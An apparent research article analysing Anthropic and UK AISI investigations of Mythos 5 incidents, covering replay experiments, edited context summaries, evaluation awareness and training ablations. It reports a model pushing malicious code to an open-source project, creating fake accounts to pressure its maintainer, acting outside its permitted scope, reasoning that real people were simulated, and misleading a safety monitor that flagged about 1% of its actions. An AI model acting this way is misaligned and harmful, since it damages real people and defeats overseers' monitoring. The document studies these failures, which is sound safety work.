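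Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

### Reminders that wear off

Even a clear instruction worked much less well if Mythos 5 had taken a few more turns since reading it. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, then measured how often the model stopped:

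| Model turns between the reminder and the restart | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes this to momentum, meaning the model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents.

There are at least two other explanations. The earlier reminder is further from the end of the context, and a model might give distant text less weight whatever comes in between. Putting an equally long stretch of neutral text after the reminder would test this. The edited history may also be misleading. If Anthropic left the original turns in place after the reminder, the context showed a model that had read the instruction and ignored it three times. Mythos 5 would rarely produce such a history, since it stopped 90% of the time when it had just read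 the reminder.

### AISI's edited summaries

AISI's incident happened under different conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of one exercise by several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in ten. Nine of those ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

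The behaviour appeared in only 21% of Mythos 5's runs, so rerunning the exercise after a change would have been a poor test of that change. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) instead restarted the most serious run just before the model submitted the malicious code. When a run grows too long for a model's context, software replaces the history with a summary, which is called compaction. AISI generated such a summary, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the tool results.

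The original summary called the real people "personas". AISI replaced this and similar wording in every condition, then added up to 16 clarifications. Some removed details that the model had cited as evidence of a simulation. Others stated that the maintainer was outside the exercise or that the attack would affect real people. AISI ran the model 25 times with each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16.

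Mythos 5 continued the attack just as often when given more clarifications. It did so in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, so the true rate there is probably at least 88%. But its answers to AISI's direct questions improved with more clarifications, and after about four, it said more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope.

AISI then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Three of 25 runs still continued (12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 30%). AISI rightly finds these three runs concerning, but the section also stopped the other 22. One of the 16 clarifications had already said that the maintainer was out of scope, so a direct order seems to have worked where a description had not. But the order also came at the end of the summary, and Anthropic's reminders worked best in that position. Moving the order earlier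 would separate the effect of its directness from the effect of its position.

The summary also retained the plan for the attack in a list of next steps. Some clarifications cast doubt on the plan, but none removed it. Mythos 5 may have continued partly because it was following the steps in its own notes, and deleting those steps would test this. AISI also counted preparing for an attack as continuing, not only carrying one out.

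Asking a model a question is itself an intervention, because it draws the model's attention to something it might not have considered otherwise. The gap between answers and behaviour therefore doesn't prove that Mythos 5 had harm in mind while it attacked. Across the models AISI tested, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. The gap also depended on the wording of the question, as six of seven models showed one when AISI asked whether attacking would hurt a real person, but only three showed a clear gap when it asked whether the maintainer was real.

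### Evidence of motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated. They listed 15 arguments they considered invalid. The most common was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Many human developers have such files, but Mythos 5 made this argument in 90% of its answers.

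All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues observed supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, but part of the pattern follows from how they measured it. A model that usually answers "simulated" will mostly give arguments for that answer, good or bad. The researchers acknowledge that the number of invalid arguments tends to rise as the answers become less truthful.

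The longer Mythos 5 spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications. To check whether new evidence justified this, AISI had Opus 5 review the tool results without Mythos 5's reasoning. Opus 5 found that the results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, gave no evidence either way in six, and supported a link in one. The trend resembles what Anthropic found when it questioned Mythos 5 at different points in its own incident.

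Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October as AISI's report. It analyses the most serious run in depth, then the other eight in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions. AISI concentrated on the most serious run and built new scenarios to test whether other models would behave similarly. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", a description that doesn't explain the behaviour.

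According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because they worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. Both have shared or agreed to share transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator.

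In Anthropic's tests, the prompts falsely said that there was no internet access. This may have contributed to the earlier incident, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for the behaviour, because Mythos 5 still described real people as simulated when AISI had provided access on purpose.

### Misconduct already in the context

Most of these replays began after the model had done something wrong, and a model might continue misbehaving simply because its context contains earlier misconduct. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its resampling.

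Giving the same history to different models shows how hard it is to interpret such replays. Anthropic restarted each incident just before a harmful action and measured how often several models declined to proceed on the next turn. The figures are approximate:

| Transcript from | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | 0% | 0% | 75% |
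| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |

The table's comparison is unfair to the original models because Anthropic chose transcripts in which they had misbehaved. This makes the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, look safer by comparison. A different model also has to continue from actions it might never have taken. On Mythos 5's transcript, most of the older models declined 53% to 67% of the time, so much of the improvement over Mythos 5 didn't require a newer model.

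Mythos 5 evidently starts attacks even in new runs, where it has no earlier misconduct to continue. Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI created 100 scenarios that began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. In these, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

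### Simulated tools and model graders

The new runs have a different weakness. They are simulated, so a model that calls its environment fake is right. In every run of Anthropic's exercise that included a severely harmful act, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people as bots or actors. These runs can't show how often models would mistake a real situation for a fake one, although the real incidents prove that this happens.

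AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because the model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. Across the 100 scenarios, it did so in 89% of runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. The attacks still broke its instructions, but they are a poor basis for predicting what it would do with real tools.

Both investigations relied on language models to grade the results. Anthropic trusts its comparisons between conditions more than its absolute rates, but these comparisons can mislead if an edit changes the grader's error rate. One of Anthropic's monitors shows how this could happen. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

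An edit that changes how a model describes its target could mislead a grader in the same way. Grading only the actions and tool results would reduce this risk. AISI tested Opus 5 and also used it to run the simulations and classify the results. A second grader from another company could check whether this affected the ranking.

### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic suggests that its newer models attacked less because of better training. AISI considers this possible but can't separate the effect of training from that of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Newer Claude models have had more safety training and also recognise tests more often, so evaluation awareness is a confounder in any comparison between generations.

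In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it respects its limits) in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models did both more often. A model that suspects an alignment test may behave more safely than it otherwise would, while a model that thinks the environment is simulated may attack because it expects no real harm. The same artificial scenario could therefore make one model look safer than it is and another more dangerous.

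A simple calculation shows how much recognition the alternative explanation needs. Suppose a newer model never attacks when it recognises a test, which happens in a share a of runs, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5. Then

new attack rate = (1 − a) × Mythos 5's attack rate

For Opus 5 in AISI's scenarios, 1% = (1 − a) × 60%, so evaluation awareness would have to affect about 98% of runs (a) to explain the whole improvement. In Anthropic's exercise, where the rates are 31% and 82%, it would have to affect only about 62% of runs, so it could fairly easily explain the whole improvement there. The AISI figure is still possible, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

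Practical obstacles explain some of the low attack rates. When Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, they mostly cited obstacles such as being unable to create an account. Opus 4.8 also ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. Such models might attack more often if attacking were easier or if they had more time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, by contrast, mostly said that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

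The problem has continued with later models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

Comparing runs with and without signs of awareness wouldn't provide such an estimate, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also differ in how tempting the attack is. A better experiment would remove the details that reveal that a scenario is a test, or suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, and then compare the attack rate with the rate after a placebo edit.

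### From trigger to training

Replays can identify what in the context sets off an attack, but not why training produced a model that responds this way. Every replay of Mythos 5 uses the same trained model, so its training, like the shop's instructions, never varies. Finding a cause in training requires comparing models that were trained differently.

Anthropic first examined the records of its training runs. During reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, the share of Mythos 5's training episodes containing mild forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% early on to 2.0% late in the stage. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes came from faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable.

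Anthropic thinks training probably did not directly reward the behaviour, because the rates did not rise during training. That inference is reasonable for the mild forms, but training could still have caused the severe form. A model could learn persistence on ordinary tasks, where it is useful, and apply it to an impossible exercise unlike any in training. Anthropic found no single root cause.

An ablation of the training itself gives stronger evidence. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with more alignment environments. These are tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding it for accepting failure. A grader then scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst:

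| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Final Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

Both later models started from the same copy, so their earlier training can't explain the difference between them. The result shows that this kind of training can reduce biased reasoning, at least in simulated tests, but not that a lack of it caused the problem. The comparison also involves only one training run of each kind. Evaluation awareness could also explain the difference if the added tasks taught the model to recognise tests of its conduct.

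Anthropic had already trained two full versions of Mythos 5, one with an early set of alignment environments and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Comparing the two versions couldn't establish this on its own, because the released one also had a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. A model trained with that penalty might be less likely to check whether a target is in scope.

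Anthropic also tested whether faulty training tasks can cause this sort of behaviour. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking (obtaining the reward without doing the task as intended). In a simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face, this model attacked in 38% of runs. None of the eight production models tested, including Mythos 5, attacked.

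The experiment shows that heavy exposure to reward hacking can be enough to cause serious misconduct. It provides less evidence about Mythos 5, which never attacked in that scenario, so the two models' misconduct may have different causes.

AISI suspects a broader cause, which is that training favours models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports it. Its researchers lack detailed information about how Anthropic trained the models and describe their evidence as relatively indirect. To test the idea, a developer would have to train several models, some with and some without rewards for tasks completed on false premises, then put them in situations where only a false conclusion would let them continue.
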